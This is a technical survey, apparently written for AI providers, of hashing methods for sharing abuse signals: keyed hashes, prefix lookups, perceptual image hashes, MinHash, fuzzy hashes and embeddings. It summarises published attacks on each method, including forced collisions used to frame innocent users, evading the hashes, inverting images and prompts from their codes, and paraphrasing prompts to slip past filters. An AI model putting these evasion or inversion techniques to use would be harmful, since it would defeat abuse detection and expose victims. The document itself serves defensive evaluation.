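A secret key makes a bigger difference. The members compute a keyed hash from the identifier and the key, usually with a method called HMAC. Someone who steals the list but not the key cannot test guesses. The thief can still see when the same hash appears twice, because the same input and key always give the same result. In a list of names, the most frequent hash probably stands for a common name.

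The key does not protect against a member that holds it. That member can hash every mobile number with the key and recover the phone numbers on the list about as easily as if there were no key, working on its own machines where no other member will notice. It can also check whether a particular journalist or a rival's customer is listed, or compute a valid code for an innocent person's address and submit it as an abuser's. If it leaks the key, outsiders can guess entries too. To shut out a member that leaves, the others must change the key and recompute every code.

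A separate service can hold the key instead. In the simplest version, members send the service their identifiers and receive the codes, so the service sees every identifier. *Protocols for Checking Compromised Credentials* (Li, Pal and colleagues, 2019) describes an oblivious pseudorandom function, which lets a member obtain the keyed code without showing the service the identifier or learning the key.

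A dishonest member then has to send every guess to the service, which can limit the number of requests, but how much this helps depends on the limit. Hagen and colleagues tested a similar defence on the messaging app Signal, which restricted how many phone numbers each account could look up. With 100 accounts, they still checked all of the roughly 505 million American mobile numbers in 25 days. A consortium knows its members and can set stricter limits, but a large provider has a legitimate reason to encode millions of identifiers and could hide guesses among them.

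If the service is dishonest and obtains the list of codes, it can run the dictionary attack with its own key. Culnane and colleagues suggest splitting a key among several people so that no one can use it alone. This makes abuse harder, but the people holding the parts could still recover the names if they worked together.

### Looking up part of a hash

A provider that checks a shared database may also want to hide what it is looking for. Sending a full hash does not hide it. Troy Hunt's *Understanding Have I Been Pwned's Use of SHA-1 and k-Anonymity* explains that anyone with the full hash of an email address can confirm a correct guess with near certainty. Have I Been Pwned, Hunt's service for checking whether passwords and email addresses have leaked, therefore offers searches that use only the beginning of a hash.

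Ali set out the method in *Validating Leaked Passwords with k-Anonymity* in 2018. If the password is "test", the user's software computes a 40-character hash that starts with a94a8 and sends only those five characters. The service returns every leaked hash that starts with the same five characters, and the software checks locally for the full hash among them. There are 1,048,576 possible five-character prefixes, and at the time each returned an average of 478 hashes.

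The service now offers the same kind of search for email addresses, using a six-character hash prefix. Hunt's *HIBP Mega Update* gives the example of test@example.com, whose prefix returns 393 entries. The method also works at large scale, since the password version handles about 18 billion requests a month.

Those six characters can help identify the address behind a search, although Hunt calls them "completely useless" for this. They have about 16.8 million possible values, so an operator with a list of 5.7 billion addresses could narrow a search to roughly 340 of them. If the operator already suspected that Provider B was checking on John Doe, and Provider B had made only a few searches, a matching prefix would nearly confirm the suspicion. If Provider B had checked ten million accounts, its searches would cover about 45% of all prefixes, so a match would be only weak evidence.

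Li and colleagues simulated a dishonest operator who knows the username behind a password search and uses the prefix to try to log in to that person's account elsewhere. Among users with no earlier leaked password, the operator guessed 71% of passwords within 1,000 attempts, 12 times the success rate without the prefix. Much of this success comes from popular passwords, since the operator can start with the most common ones that match the prefix. The simulation assumes that the operator can link each search to a username, which will often be difficult when a website sends searches for many users at once.

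Li and colleagues remove this leak from searches for a username and password together by taking the prefix from the hash of the username alone, so it reveals nothing about the password. That would not help a consortium looking for a banned account, because the searcher wants to hide the username or email address itself. Private set intersection would hide more, but in 2019 it needed too much bandwidth for databases with billions of entries.

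Searching by prefix also does little to protect the people in the database. Each reply can contain hundreds of hashes that the searcher did not ask about. This matters less for leaked passwords, which criminals can often find anyway. But if members searched a database of suspected abusers this way, and it used ordinary hashes of phone numbers, a member looking up one account could also recover the numbers of strangers whose hashes start with the same characters.

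## Perceptual hashes for matching altered images

Perceptual hashes can match the scam operator's portrait even after someone has resized it, which cryptographic hashes can't. But they sometimes also match photographs of different people, and abusers can defeat them with fairly simple edits. The hashes also reveal something about the picture, although researchers disagree about how much.

### From picture to code

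Researchers have mostly tested PDQ, PhotoDNA and NeuralHash, three hashes that large companies developed. All three shrink an image, measure some of its features and turn the measurements into a code.

PDQ, a perceptual hash that Facebook published in 2019, reduces a picture to a grid of 64 by 64 brightness values. It then uses the discrete cosine transform, a calculation also used in JPEG compression, to describe the grid as a sum of light-and-dark waves. PDQ keeps 256 numbers that describe the broader waves and turns each into a bit, which is 1 if the number is above the median and 0 if it isn't. Halving the size of a picture changes few of these bits, because PDQ shrinks the original to the same small grid.

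Microsoft and Dartmouth College developed PhotoDNA in 2009 and never published the method, so researchers work from a leaked program and outsiders' descriptions of it. According to these descriptions, PhotoDNA shrinks the picture to 26 by 26 pixels, converts it to greyscale and divides it into 36 overlapping squares. In each square, it adds up how sharply the brightness changes in each of four directions: left, right, up and down. The result is 144 numbers from 0 to 255, or 1,152 bits. Because the squares overlap, trimming a thin strip off the edge should change only part of the hash.

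NeuralHash, which Apple introduced in 2021, uses a neural network trained to give similar outputs for pictures that look alike. It reduces the output to 96 numbers and turns each into one bit that records whether it is positive. Apple planned to use NeuralHash with a cryptographic matching protocol to find known child abuse images in people's iCloud photos. It dropped the plan after heavy criticism, but the software is still on Apple devices.

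To compare two PDQ or NeuralHash codes, a provider counts the bits that differ. A PhotoDNA code is a list of 144 numbers, so the provider measures how far apart the numbers in the two lists are. The L1 distance is the sum of the differences, and the L2 distance is the square root of the sum of their squares. If every number differs by 12, the L1 distance is 1,728 and the L2 distance is 144. Both are just within the thresholds of 1,800 (L1) and 150 (L2) that some researchers have used. Microsoft has not disclosed which distance or threshold it uses.

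### Choosing a threshold

To find thresholds that would avoid false matches, Prokos, Fendley and colleagues (2023), in *Squint Hard Enough*, compared every pair in a set of 157 different pictures. The smallest distance between any two was 92 bits under PDQ and 1,809 under PhotoDNA's L1 distance, so they chose thresholds of 90 and 1,800. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Atkscopes*, repeated the comparison with the same public dataset and also got 92 for PDQ, but 3,855 for PhotoDNA. They do not explain why their PhotoDNA figure is more than twice as high.

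A threshold that separates 157 pictures may also fail on millions, because a larger collection contains many more pairs that could match by chance. *MONET* (2026) describes removing duplicates from a large image dataset with pHash, a 64-bit relative of PDQ. At a threshold of 2 bits, pHash found copies that looked the same. At looser thresholds, it began to group copies with unrelated pictures that had a similar layout. The hash records little more than the rough arrangement of light and dark, so one portrait against a plain wall may have nearly the same hash as many others.

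A tight threshold misses altered copies. In *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks*, Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024) made four ordinary edits to 1,000 pictures and measured how many bits of each picture's hash changed.

| Edit | Bits changed | PDQ | PhotoDNA | NeuralHash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | At least 10% | 0% of pictures | 3% | 0% |
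| Resizing | At least 10% | 27% | 99% | 22% |
| Resizing | At least 30% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Darkened corners | At least 30% | 44% | 94% | 57% |
| Rotation | At least 30% | 100% | 100% | 96% |

If the consortium treated two PDQ codes as a match when they differed in fewer than 10% of their bits, it would miss about a quarter of the resized copies. Even with a threshold of 30%, it would miss every rotated copy, because rotation moves the light and dark areas to different parts of the grid.

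This table probably understates PhotoDNA's performance. Madden and colleagues counted differing bits for all three hashes, but PhotoDNA's own distance measure compares the values of the numbers in its hash. When one of those numbers rises from 127 to 128, all eight of its bits change, even though the number increases by only 1.

The studies also disagree about compression. Madden and colleagues found that it does almost no harm to matching, but Prokos and colleagues found that PDQ recognised only 54% of the pictures in one compressed set and 34% in another, even with the loose threshold of 90 bits. In the same test, PDQ recognised 99% of pictures with at least 70% cropped away. That is hard to believe, since compression keeps the whole scene and heavy cropping removes most of it, so Madden and colleagues' result is more plausible.

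### How often different people match

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* (USENIX Security 2026), tested how often NeuralHash and PhotoDNA match photographs that nobody has altered to cause a match. They used CelebA, a public set of 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces, and the same number of pictures without people, taken from a collection called PASS. They also made four blurred versions of the faces, since child abuse images often have blurred faces. The researchers compared the pictures whenever two codes matched and counted unclear cases in the hash's favour.

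It would take about 2<sup>48</sup> pictures, or 281 trillion, for an ideal 96-bit hash to give two different ones the same code. This is far fewer than the 2<sup>96</sup> possible codes because each new picture can match any earlier one. With unblurred faces, NeuralHash produced its first false match after about 2<sup>16</sup> pictures.

| Hash and pictures | False matches | Pictures before the first false match | Missed matches |
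|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralHash, unblurred faces | 12 | About 70,000 (2<sup>16.1</sup>) | 64.7% |
| NeuralHash, light blur | 12 | About 38,000 (2<sup>15.2</sup>) | 65.9% |
| NeuralHash, only the face blurred | 6 | About 70,000 (2<sup>16.1</sup>) | 77.3% |
| NeuralHash, medium blur | 126 | About 6,200 (2<sup>12.6</sup>) | 57.9% |
| NeuralHash, heavy blur | 270 | About 3,100 (2<sup>11.6</sup>) | 47.3% |
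| PhotoDNA, unblurred faces, L2 threshold 150 | 1 | About 131,000 (2<sup>17</sup>) | 24.1% |
| PhotoDNA, unblurred faces, L2 threshold 175 | 32 | About 25,000 (2<sup>14.6</sup>) | 17.8% |

Neither hash produced a false match among the pictures without people. Faces are a problem because they resemble one another, which makes their codes similar too. In an ideal code, each bit is 1 half the time, whatever the other bits are. For faces, 30 of NeuralHash's 96 bits were 1 less than 35% or more than 65% of the time. If a bit is 1 with probability p, two codes agree on it with probability p² + (1 − p)². This probability is 0.5 for an evenly split bit and 0.68 for a bit that is 1 in 80% of pictures.

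These uneven bits would lower the expected number of pictures only from 2<sup>48</sup> to about 2<sup>43.5</sup>, which is still 12 trillion. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from bits that tend to change together. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found that 14% of bit pairs agreed clearly more or less often than chance would predict, compared with 0.2% for pictures without people. They estimate that, for unblurred faces, NeuralHash produces as many false matches as an ideal code of about 31 bits. PhotoDNA's 1,152-bit hash is equivalent to an ideal code of about 34 bits at a threshold of 150, and 29 bits at 175.

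The two PhotoDNA thresholds came from an earlier study by Martin Steinebach, which reported no false matches below a distance of 200. But Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found a false match at 144. They stopped at 225 because false matches increased sharply beyond that distance.

The missed-match rates need more caution. The researchers judged that at least 4,629 face pictures should match another picture, but these included separate photographs of people in nearly the same pose as well as copies of a single photograph. A provider looking for a known scam portrait might not want the next shot from the same photo session to match. The researchers also counted only exact matches for NeuralHash, although Apple's documents indicate that its system would accept near matches too. Accepting near matches would reduce missed matches but add false matches.

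CelebA is also a narrow collection, mostly of celebrities facing the camera, and more than 70% of the pictures show white people. The researchers asked organisations that hold child abuse images to help test the hashes on those images, but had received no positive response when they submitted the paper. Error rates could be quite different for such images, or for the mixture that people upload to an AI provider.

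Still, the basic finding is solid. Apple reproduced all the NeuralHash results, and Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel confirm that their PhotoDNA results apply to the version now in use. A newer NeuralHash model, which Apple began installing on Macs around the end of 2023, gave 12 false matches for unblurred faces as well, and more than 1,000 for heavily blurred ones.

### Where "1 in 50 billion" comes from

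In 2023 the European Commission told the European Parliament that PhotoDNA's false-match rate was at most 1 in 50 billion, "based on testing". Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel traced the figure to 2019 testimony to the US Congress by Hany Farid, who developed PhotoDNA with Microsoft. Farid did not explain in that testimony how the rate was measured.

An article that Farid published in 2018 gives the same number as a requirement. In 2008, before PhotoDNA existed, Farid, Microsoft and the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) agreed that a suitable hash should wrongly flag no more than one image in 50 billion. The figure may therefore have started as a design goal and later been reported as a test result. Somebody may have tested it in between, but no one has published such a test.

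The figure is hard to compare with the new results because they measure different things. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel report the share of pictures that match at least one different picture in the same collection. That share grows with the size of the collection, as in their estimates for larger sets of unblurred faces.

| Hash | 1 million pictures | 10 million | 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralHash | 0.06% | 0.55% | 5.46% |
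| PhotoDNA, threshold 150 | 0.005% | 0.05% | 0.51% |
| PhotoDNA, threshold 175 | 0.16% | 1.6% | 16.1% |

A provider that checks uploads against a shared list makes fewer comparisons than this, because it does not compare the uploads with one another. The false-match rate per pair is therefore more useful here. The 202,599 faces form about 20.5 billion pairs, so one false match at a threshold of 150 is a rate of roughly 1 in 20 billion. At a threshold of 175, the rate is about 1 in 600 million.

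The 2008 requirement of "1 in 50 billion" applies to each image, and a provider compares each image with the whole list. The result at a threshold of 150 is not far from that figure if it is counted per comparison, especially since the result depends on one pair of photographs. But suppose a provider checks ten million face photographs a day against a million shared codes, and all the photographs resemble those in CelebA. It would get around 500 false matches a day at a threshold of 150 and 16,000 at 175. A rate of one image in 50 billion would give it one false match every 14 years.

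Real uploads include landscapes, screenshots and diagrams, so the number would probably be much lower. The consortium could also require several matches before acting. Apple's engineers have said that its planned system would flag an account only after about 30 matches, followed by further checks. Apple claimed that this whole system would wrongly flag fewer than one account in a trillion each year. False matches between single photographs therefore don't disprove that claim, but no independent evidence supports it.

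For a scam portrait, however, a consortium might have only one picture. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), a report on establishing where images come from, recommends that people review possible matches because of false matches and attacks. The reviewer needs the original picture, or a small version of it, to compare with the upload. If the consortium shares only hashes, a reviewer at Provider B can see the picture a user uploaded there but not the one Provider A flagged.

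### Evasion and forced matches

A forced match is harder than evasion, because the attacker has to bring a picture's code close to one particular code instead of just moving it away from one. Both are possible because a small change to a picture usually causes only a small change in its code, which is also what makes perceptual hashes useful. An attacker who can compute codes can therefore try small changes and keep those that move the code in the right direction, without understanding how the hash works.

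Prokos and colleagues tried to force matches between 30 random pairs of pictures. They needed the target picture's hash, but not the picture itself. They succeeded with all 30 pairs for PDQ and with 90% for PhotoDNA, where each attack took about four hours. They could also make the PDQ hashes identical, though this left heavy visible noise. In another test, they altered a photograph of a boat so that its PhotoDNA hash no longer matched the original's, though a person could still easily recognize the photograph.

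Zhang and colleagues made these attacks faster by altering each picture at the scale that the hash measures. PDQ responds to patterns across the whole picture, PhotoDNA to patches and NeuralHash to fine detail, so adding noise one pixel at a time is inefficient against PDQ and PhotoDNA. Forcing a match for PhotoDNA took half an hour on an ordinary desktop processor, but the faster attacks changed the pictures about twice as much as those of Prokos and colleagues. Attacking NeuralHash also required a full copy of its neural network.

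Madden and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion, describing the same hashes as having "notable robustness". They tested 100 pictures.

| | Prokos and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Madden and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced match, PDQ | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Forced match, PhotoDNA | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| Forced match, NeuralHash | Not tested | 92–98% | 0% |
| Evasion, PDQ | Not tested | 100% | 1% |
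| Evasion, PhotoDNA | Examples, no rate given | 100% | 92% |
| Evasion, NeuralHash | Not tested | 100% | 28% |
| Limit on visible change | None fixed | None fixed | 0.1 on the study's scale |

Much of the disagreement comes from how many hash computations each study allowed. Madden and colleagues stopped after about 5,000. By their count, Prokos and colleagues used about 600,000 for PDQ and two million for PhotoDNA. Madden and colleagues also rejected any result with too much visible noise. The matches that Prokos and colleagues forced had about twice the noise allowed by that limit for PhotoDNA and four times for PDQ.

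The limit on noise makes sense for many attacks. A romance scammer needs a portrait that looks real, and a harmless picture covered in speckles might make a reviewer suspicious. The limit on attempts is less realistic, because PDQ is public, PhotoDNA has leaked and anyone can extract NeuralHash from an Apple device. An attacker can therefore make as many attempts as they like without any provider noticing. The limit would hold if providers kept the hash on their own servers and blocked anyone who sent thousands of similar pictures. Madden and colleagues also worked with copies on their own machines, and they made so few attempts partly because the software was slow.

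Madden and colleagues also chose thresholds that favoured the hashes. They counted a forced match only if the codes differed in less than 10% of their bits, and an evasion only if the codes differed in at least 30%. A real system would have to use one threshold for both. If a consortium used 10%, an abuser could evade it by changing only 10% of the bits, which Madden and colleagues managed for 64% of pictures with PDQ, 99% with NeuralHash and 100% with PhotoDNA. Forced matches still failed when they loosened the requirement to 30%. Their work is therefore decent evidence that forcing a match is difficult with few attempts and little noise, but weak evidence that the hashes resist evasion.

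Later work on PhotoDNA gives even less reason to rely on a limit on attempts. *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function* (Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, March 2026) gives a mathematical description of a function that produced the same codes as PhotoDNA for a large set of test pictures. The description shows that the code responds to changes in a picture in simple, predictable ways, so an attacker can calculate which changes to make instead of finding them by trial and error. Deryck and colleagues forced matches and evaded detection with success rates close to 100%, in seconds or minutes on a personal laptop. They tested the attacks on PhotoDNA itself as well as on their description of it.

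Researchers are developing both new attacks on perceptual hashes and new defenses. Krylov, Rakhov and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Targeted Black-Box Attacks on Perceptual Hash Algorithms*, used a language model to search for new attack programs. *Double Down on Defense* (2026) presents DualShield, which makes neural-network hashes harder to evade without retraining them. It would not directly help PDQ or PhotoDNA, which have no neural network. Madden and colleagues suggested flipping some of a code's bits at random to mislead attackers. With 10% of the bits flipped, the best evasion rate in their tests against PhotoDNA fell from 92% to 27% at the 30% threshold, but it stayed at 100% at the 10% threshold.

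Most scammers can avoid a match with simpler methods, such as rotating the portrait or darkening its corners, and a scammer with an image model can generate a new face. A perceptual hash is best at catching people who reuse a picture without trying to disguise it, which probably describes many scammers.

Forced matches are a greater danger to innocent users. Anyone who obtains a code from the shared list could spread harmless-looking pictures that match it, and people who passed them on would appear to be sharing prohibited content. Prokos and colleagues also describe an attack in which someone makes a prohibited image whose code matches a harmless picture, such as a political meme, and gets that image added to the database. A reviewer would see an image that belongs there, but the database would then flag everyone who shared the meme. A member of a consortium would be well placed to do this,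 since members decide what to submit.

Human review catches many such cases if the provider can see the uploaded picture, as AI providers normally can. It works less well when an attacker produces thousands of matches to exhaust the reviewers, or when a provider closes accounts first and reviews them later.

### What a code reveals about the picture

The harm from a stolen list of perceptual hashes depends on how much of each picture the thief can reconstruct. NCMEC runs Take It Down, a service for people who fear that sexual images taken of them before they turned 18 will spread online. The user's device computes a hash of each image, and only the hash goes to NCMEC and participating platforms. The service received more than 48,000 reports in 2023. Its website told users that nobody could recreate a picture from its hash, and GIFCT has made a similar claim about the hashes its members share.

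In *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools*, Hawkes, Weinert and colleagues (2024) tested whether images can be reconstructed from their hashes. They found that the removal tool Take It Down uses PDQ, and they tried to reverse PDQ, PhotoDNA, NeuralHash and a simpler hash called aHash. For ethical reasons, they used celebrity faces from CelebA instead of sexual images. They trained a neural network on 1,000 faces and their hashes, then had it reconstruct other faces from their hashes alone. Training took around 86 hours on a 2015 graphics card with 8 GB of memory.

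For all four hashes, the network produced faces that shared recognisable features with the originals, including hair colour, hair length and face shape, and it recovered some of the background. PhotoDNA gave arguably the best results, which makes sense because its hashes are the longest. Hawkes and colleagues concluded that people should treat the hashes almost as carefully as the pictures.

The numerical scores are less convincing than the sample pictures. Hawkes and colleagues hashed each reconstruction and measured the share of bits that matched the original's hash. Two unrelated hashes match on about half their bits by chance, which undercuts their argument that a score of 50% means the network got half of the picture's features right. PDQ reconstructions scored with PDQ averaged only 54.8%. PhotoDNA reconstructions did better, averaging 61% under PDQ, 74% under NeuralHash and 87% under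 aHash, but even these scores are hard to interpret without knowing how two random celebrity faces would compare.

Madden and colleagues also tried inversion and reached a much more reassuring conclusion. They had some success with faces and handwritten digits, but only from PhotoDNA codes. They could not recover anything meaningful from the codes of varied photographs of objects and animals, even after turning the pictures black and white to make the task easier. They think a network trained on similar pictures learns what a typical one looks like and uses the code to adjust it. A network trained only on faces will produce a face from any code.

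The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, since both recovered some information about faces from PhotoDNA hashes. Hawkes and colleagues considered revealing hair colour and face shape a serious leak, whereas Madden and colleagues asked whether anyone could match the reconstruction to the right person and found that they could not. Both standards are reasonable. A stranger probably couldn't identify someone from a blurry reconstruction, but a classmate who already suspected who it was might feel more certain after seeing the right hair and background.

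A failed attack also doesn't prove that a better one would fail. Hawkes and colleagues used little computing power and few training pictures, and they expect that more of both would bring the results closer to the originals. *Model Inversion Attack Against Deep Hashing* (2025) applies newer image-generating models to hashes that neural networks compute. The attack is meant to produce realistic pictures with the same kind of content as the original, which is easier than recovering a particular photograph.

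There is now strong evidence that PhotoDNA codes can be at least partly reversed. Athalye published an inversion attack in 2021, two years after a study carried out with Microsoft concluded that the codes resist attempts to classify what a picture shows. Deryck and colleagues have since recovered the rough shapes in pictures from their PhotoDNA codes. They tested a large and varied set of images, so the leak does not seem to depend on all the pictures being faces. Their result does not apply to PDQ, which Take It Down uses and whose code is less than a quarter as long.

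Someone who already has a picture can compute its hash and look for it in the list, without having to reconstruct a picture from a hash. The same is true of hashed files and email addresses. If the list behind Take It Down leaked, a blackmailer holding the photographs could check whether the victim had reported them.

Longer codes could reduce false matches, but Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, as well as Madden and colleagues, note that they also reveal more about the picture. PhotoDNA's long code made fewer false matches than NeuralHash at the stricter threshold but was the easiest of the three to invert. Hawkes and colleagues therefore suggest hiding the codes with private set intersection, so that a platform would learn only which reported pictures it already holds. They wrote to NCMEC twice in 2023 about their results and offered to share details, but had received no reply by publication.

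## Similarity hashes for text, prompts and files

Similarity hashes work for text and program files roughly as perceptual hashes work for pictures. They find copied templates after small edits, but they would miss the scam operator's reworded prompt because they compare characters or words rather than meaning. Embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent meaning, could probably match the two prompts, but an attacker can often recover a short text from its embedding.

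### How MinHash compares two texts

MinHash estimates how much two texts overlap. Leskovec (2025) describes the steps in *CS246*, a Stanford course on large datasets. The provider first splits a text into overlapping pieces, often of eight to ten characters. With nine characters, the first three pieces of Provider A's prompt are "write a w", "rite a wa" and "ite a war". The provider hashes every piece to a number and keeps the smallest. It repeats this with, say, 100 different hash functions, and the 100 smallest numbers form the text's signature. To compare two texts, it counts the positions where their signatures have the same number.

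On average, the share of matching positions equals the *Jaccard similarity*, the number of pieces that both texts contain divided by the number of different pieces in the two texts together. A hash function effectively shuffles these pieces, so each is equally likely to have the smallest hash value. The two texts have the same minimum exactly when the piece with that value occurs in both, so the chance of a match is the share of pieces that both texts contain.

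With capitals and commas ignored, Provider A's prompt has 61 pieces and Provider B's has 62. They share only three, which come from "engineer" and from the start of "a widowed" and "a widower", so their similarity is 3 out of 120, or 0.025. If the operator had reused the first prompt and changed only "engineer" to "surgeon", the two versions would share 45 of 76 pieces, a similarity of 0.59. Changing one word in a short prompt lowers the similarity a lot because it alters every piece that overlaps the word. In a template of 1,000 characters, the same change would leave a similarity of about 0.97.

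### Finding matches without comparing every pair

A million texts form about 500 billion pairs, which would take more than five days to compare at a million pairs a second. *Locality-sensitive hashing* avoids most of that work. It sorts texts into groups so that similar texts are likely to share a group, and the provider compares only texts within the same group.

With MinHash, the provider cuts each signature into b bands of r numbers. Two texts become candidates for a match if every number agrees in at least one band. If their similarity is s, all r numbers in a given band agree with probability s<sup>r</sup>. No band agrees with probability (1 − s<sup>r</sup>)<sup>b</sup>, so the chance that the pair becomes a candidate is

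1 − (1 − s<sup>r</sup>)<sup>b</sup>

Leskovec works this out for 20 bands of five numbers. At a similarity of 0.8, a band agrees with probability 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or 0.328. All 20 bands disagree with probability 0.672<sup>20</sup>, or about 0.00035, so the chance of finding the pair is about 0.9996. At a similarity of 0.3, a band agrees with probability 0.00243, and the pair still becomes a candidate with probability of about 0.05. Longer bands reduce these unwanted candidates but miss more real matches.

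| Similarity of the two texts | Chance of becoming a candidate, 20 bands of 5 | Chance, 10 bands of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.7% | 0.006% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 1% |
| 0.6 | 80% | 6% |
| 0.7 | 97.5% | 25% |
| 0.8 | 99.96% | 68% |

The provider can then discard most of the unwanted candidates by comparing their full signatures. With 20 bands of five, the "surgeon" version of the prompt has a 78% chance of becoming a candidate, while Provider B's reworded prompt has about one chance in five million.

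MinHash should therefore work well for detecting abusers who reuse one text with small variations, as in the distillation campaigns against Claude. But honest people also copy prompts from websites and colleagues.

A MinHash signature also reveals some of the text. Each number in the signature is the hash of a piece of the text, so anyone who knows the hash functions can run a dictionary attack using common phrases or whole prompts. Short inputs are especially exposed, and researchers have used graph matching to re-identify people from MinHash encodings of their names.

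### SimHash

SimHash produces a single short code for a text, often 64 bits long. It hashes each word to a code of the same length, then sets each bit of the final code to 1 if more words have a 1 than a 0 at that position. Replacing one word in a long text changes few of these bits, so the Hamming distance between the two texts' codes stays small. The provider can give common words less weight.

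The distance reflects the angle between the two texts' word counts. A list of how often each word occurs in a text defines a direction in space, and two texts with the same mix of words point the same way. The probability that each bit differs is roughly the angle divided by 180 degrees. The scam operator's two prompts are about 68 degrees apart, so around 24 of their 64 bits should differ, compared with 32 for texts that share no words. Most of the similarity comes from the word "a", which occurs twice in each prompt. Without it, the expected distance is about 29.

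### ssdeep and TLSH

Security companies have long recognised variants of malware using *fuzzy hashes*, which are similarity hashes that work on the raw bytes of any file. An AI provider could share the fuzzy hash of a malicious program that someone wrote with its model.

One of the oldest similarity hashes, ssdeep, looks for identical blocks. It slides a seven-byte window along the file and starts a new block wherever the bytes in the window meet a certain condition. An added byte therefore normally changes only the blocks nearby, whereas if blocks had a fixed length, adding one byte at the start would shift every block after it. Each block becomes one character in a code of up to 64 characters. The similarity score runs from 0 to 100 and depends on how many edits would turn one code into the other. It is always 0 if the files differ greatly in size or their codes share no run of seven characters.

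TLSH instead summarizes the overall mix of short byte patterns in a file. It slides a five-byte window along the file and counts combinations of three bytes from each window in 128 buckets. The hash records whether each bucket's count is in the lowest, second, third or highest quarter, along with the file's approximate length. The distance between two hashes is 0 when the files are practically identical, and it has no upper limit.

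TLSH needs an input of at least 50 bytes, and the scam operator's prompts are only slightly longer, at 69 and 72 characters. Pagani, Dell'Amico and Balzarotti note in *Beyond Precision and Recall* (2018) that TLSH can link texts merely because they are in the same language. It therefore seems a poor choice for short prompts, where a few common words make up much of the text.

Malware analysts already exchange both kinds of hash. Pagani and colleagues called ssdeep the de facto standard for sharing information about known malware. The adopters listed on TLSH's website include VirusTotal, a malware database, and STIX 2.1, a standard format for threat information.

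### How often these hashes are wrong

The most favourable figures for TLSH come from Trend Micro, the security company that developed it, and are repeated in Magonia's *Operationalizing TLSH Fuzzy Hashing*. With a threshold of 100, TLSH detected 94.5% of similar files and falsely matched 6.43% of different ones. Lowering the threshold to 30 reduced false matches to 0.00181%, but also reduced detection to 32.2%.

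Even the second false-match rate could be a burden if it applies to each comparison. A provider that checks 10,000 files against a list of 100,000 codes would then get about 18,000 false matches. A threshold of 30 can also miss obvious copying. In a demonstration in *Malware/Spear Phishing Detection* (2022), two scam messages that differed only in the name had a distance of 32.

In *BCD*, Tan (2021) compared all four methods on a harder task, using program functions from Mirai, malware that attackers had compiled for nine types of processor. Tan compared 893,116 pairs of functions and counted the 3,473 pairs with the same name as true matches.

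| Method | Looser threshold: true matches found | Different pairs falsely matched | Stricter threshold: true matches found | Different pairs falsely matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MinHash | 79.1% | 6.6% | 53.3% | 1.1% |
| SimHash | 51.6% | 4.9% | 35.6% | 1.3% |
| ssdeep | 62.5% | 5.0% | 37.1% | 1.1% |
| TLSH | 47.9% | 4.7% | 32.2% | 0.8% |

MinHash did best, but even at the stricter threshold it produced about five false matches for every true one, because non-matching pairs were far more common. Ssdeep beat SimHash and TLSH at the thresholds in the table, but Tan ranked it last overall because it found at most 62.5% of the true matches at any threshold. TLSH did much worse than in Trend Micro's figures. At a threshold of 100, it found 57.2% of true matches and falsely matched 10.1% of non-matching pairs. This gap isn't surprising, since the same function can look quite different on two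 processors. A consortium therefore can't take a threshold from one kind of file and expect the same error rates on another. Neither set of figures comes from prompts.

*Bytewise approximate matching* (Jakobs, Mahr and colleagues, 2025) also found "generally unsatisfactory" results when comparing thousands of Windows malware samples. ssdeep failed to match most samples with others from the same malware family. TLSH found more of these matches but also matched samples from different families unless the threshold was strict.

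Some harmless system files matched malware because both contained the same default icons or were written in Go, a programming language that adds a lot of standard code to every program. Prompts could produce similar false matches if thousands of customers begin theirs with the same standard instructions.

### Evasion and paraphrase

An attacker needs only the file and the public hashing software to evade a fuzzy hash. Pagani and colleagues tested small changes to a program of more than 150,000 instructions. In some cases, changing just a few instructions reduced ssdeep's similarity score to zero. A small insertion can shift later parts of a program, which forces the compiler to adjust addresses throughout the file and leaves hardly any block identical. TLSH still gave a high similarity score after thousands of changes, because they barely affected the overall mix of byte patterns.

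TLSH's designers reached a similar conclusion in *Using Randomization to Attack Similarity Digests*, a 2014 study of programs, source code, web pages and images. According to the project's technical overview, TLSH (2021), they could fairly easily alter files to evade ssdeep without breaking them, but found TLSH much harder to evade. The designers have an interest in that result, though Pagani and colleagues' independent tests support it. But *Comparative Analysis of Hash-based Malware Clustering via K-Means* (2025) concludes that no similarity hash deals with evasion effectively. Malware authors also routinely compress or encrypt their programs, which hides most of the bytes these methods compare.

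Disguising a prompt is easier than disguising malware. Changing the wrong instruction breaks a program, but a request to a language model works in almost any wording, and the model can also generate the new wording. The scam operator's second prompt keeps the widower, the engineer and the job at sea, yet it shares only 2.5% of its pieces with the first. A looser threshold would not help much, because many unrelated prompts also overlap by 2.5%.

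### Matching meaning with embeddings

An embedding model turns a text into an embedding, which is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Its developers train it to give texts with similar meanings similar embeddings, even if the texts have few words in common. The usual measure of similarity between embeddings is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The scam operator's two prompts mean nearly the same thing, so their embeddings should be close together.

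All members would need to use the same embedding model, because embeddings from different models can't be compared directly. They would also have to accept a different kind of false match. A novelist writing about a lonely widower on an oil rig might send a prompt with almost the same meaning as the scammer's. MinHash would probably distinguish the two prompts, but an embedding might not.

### Recovering prompts from their embeddings

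Companies sometimes store embeddings instead of text because they believe the text can't be recovered. Early attacks recovered some of the words but not their order, according to *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025). In 2023, Morris and colleagues published vec2text, which recovers whole sentences. One neural network makes a first guess at the text. A second compares the guess's embedding with the stolen one and revises the guess, several times if necessary. In the best result, vec2text exactly recovered 92% of texts that were 32 tokens long, or roughly 24 English words.

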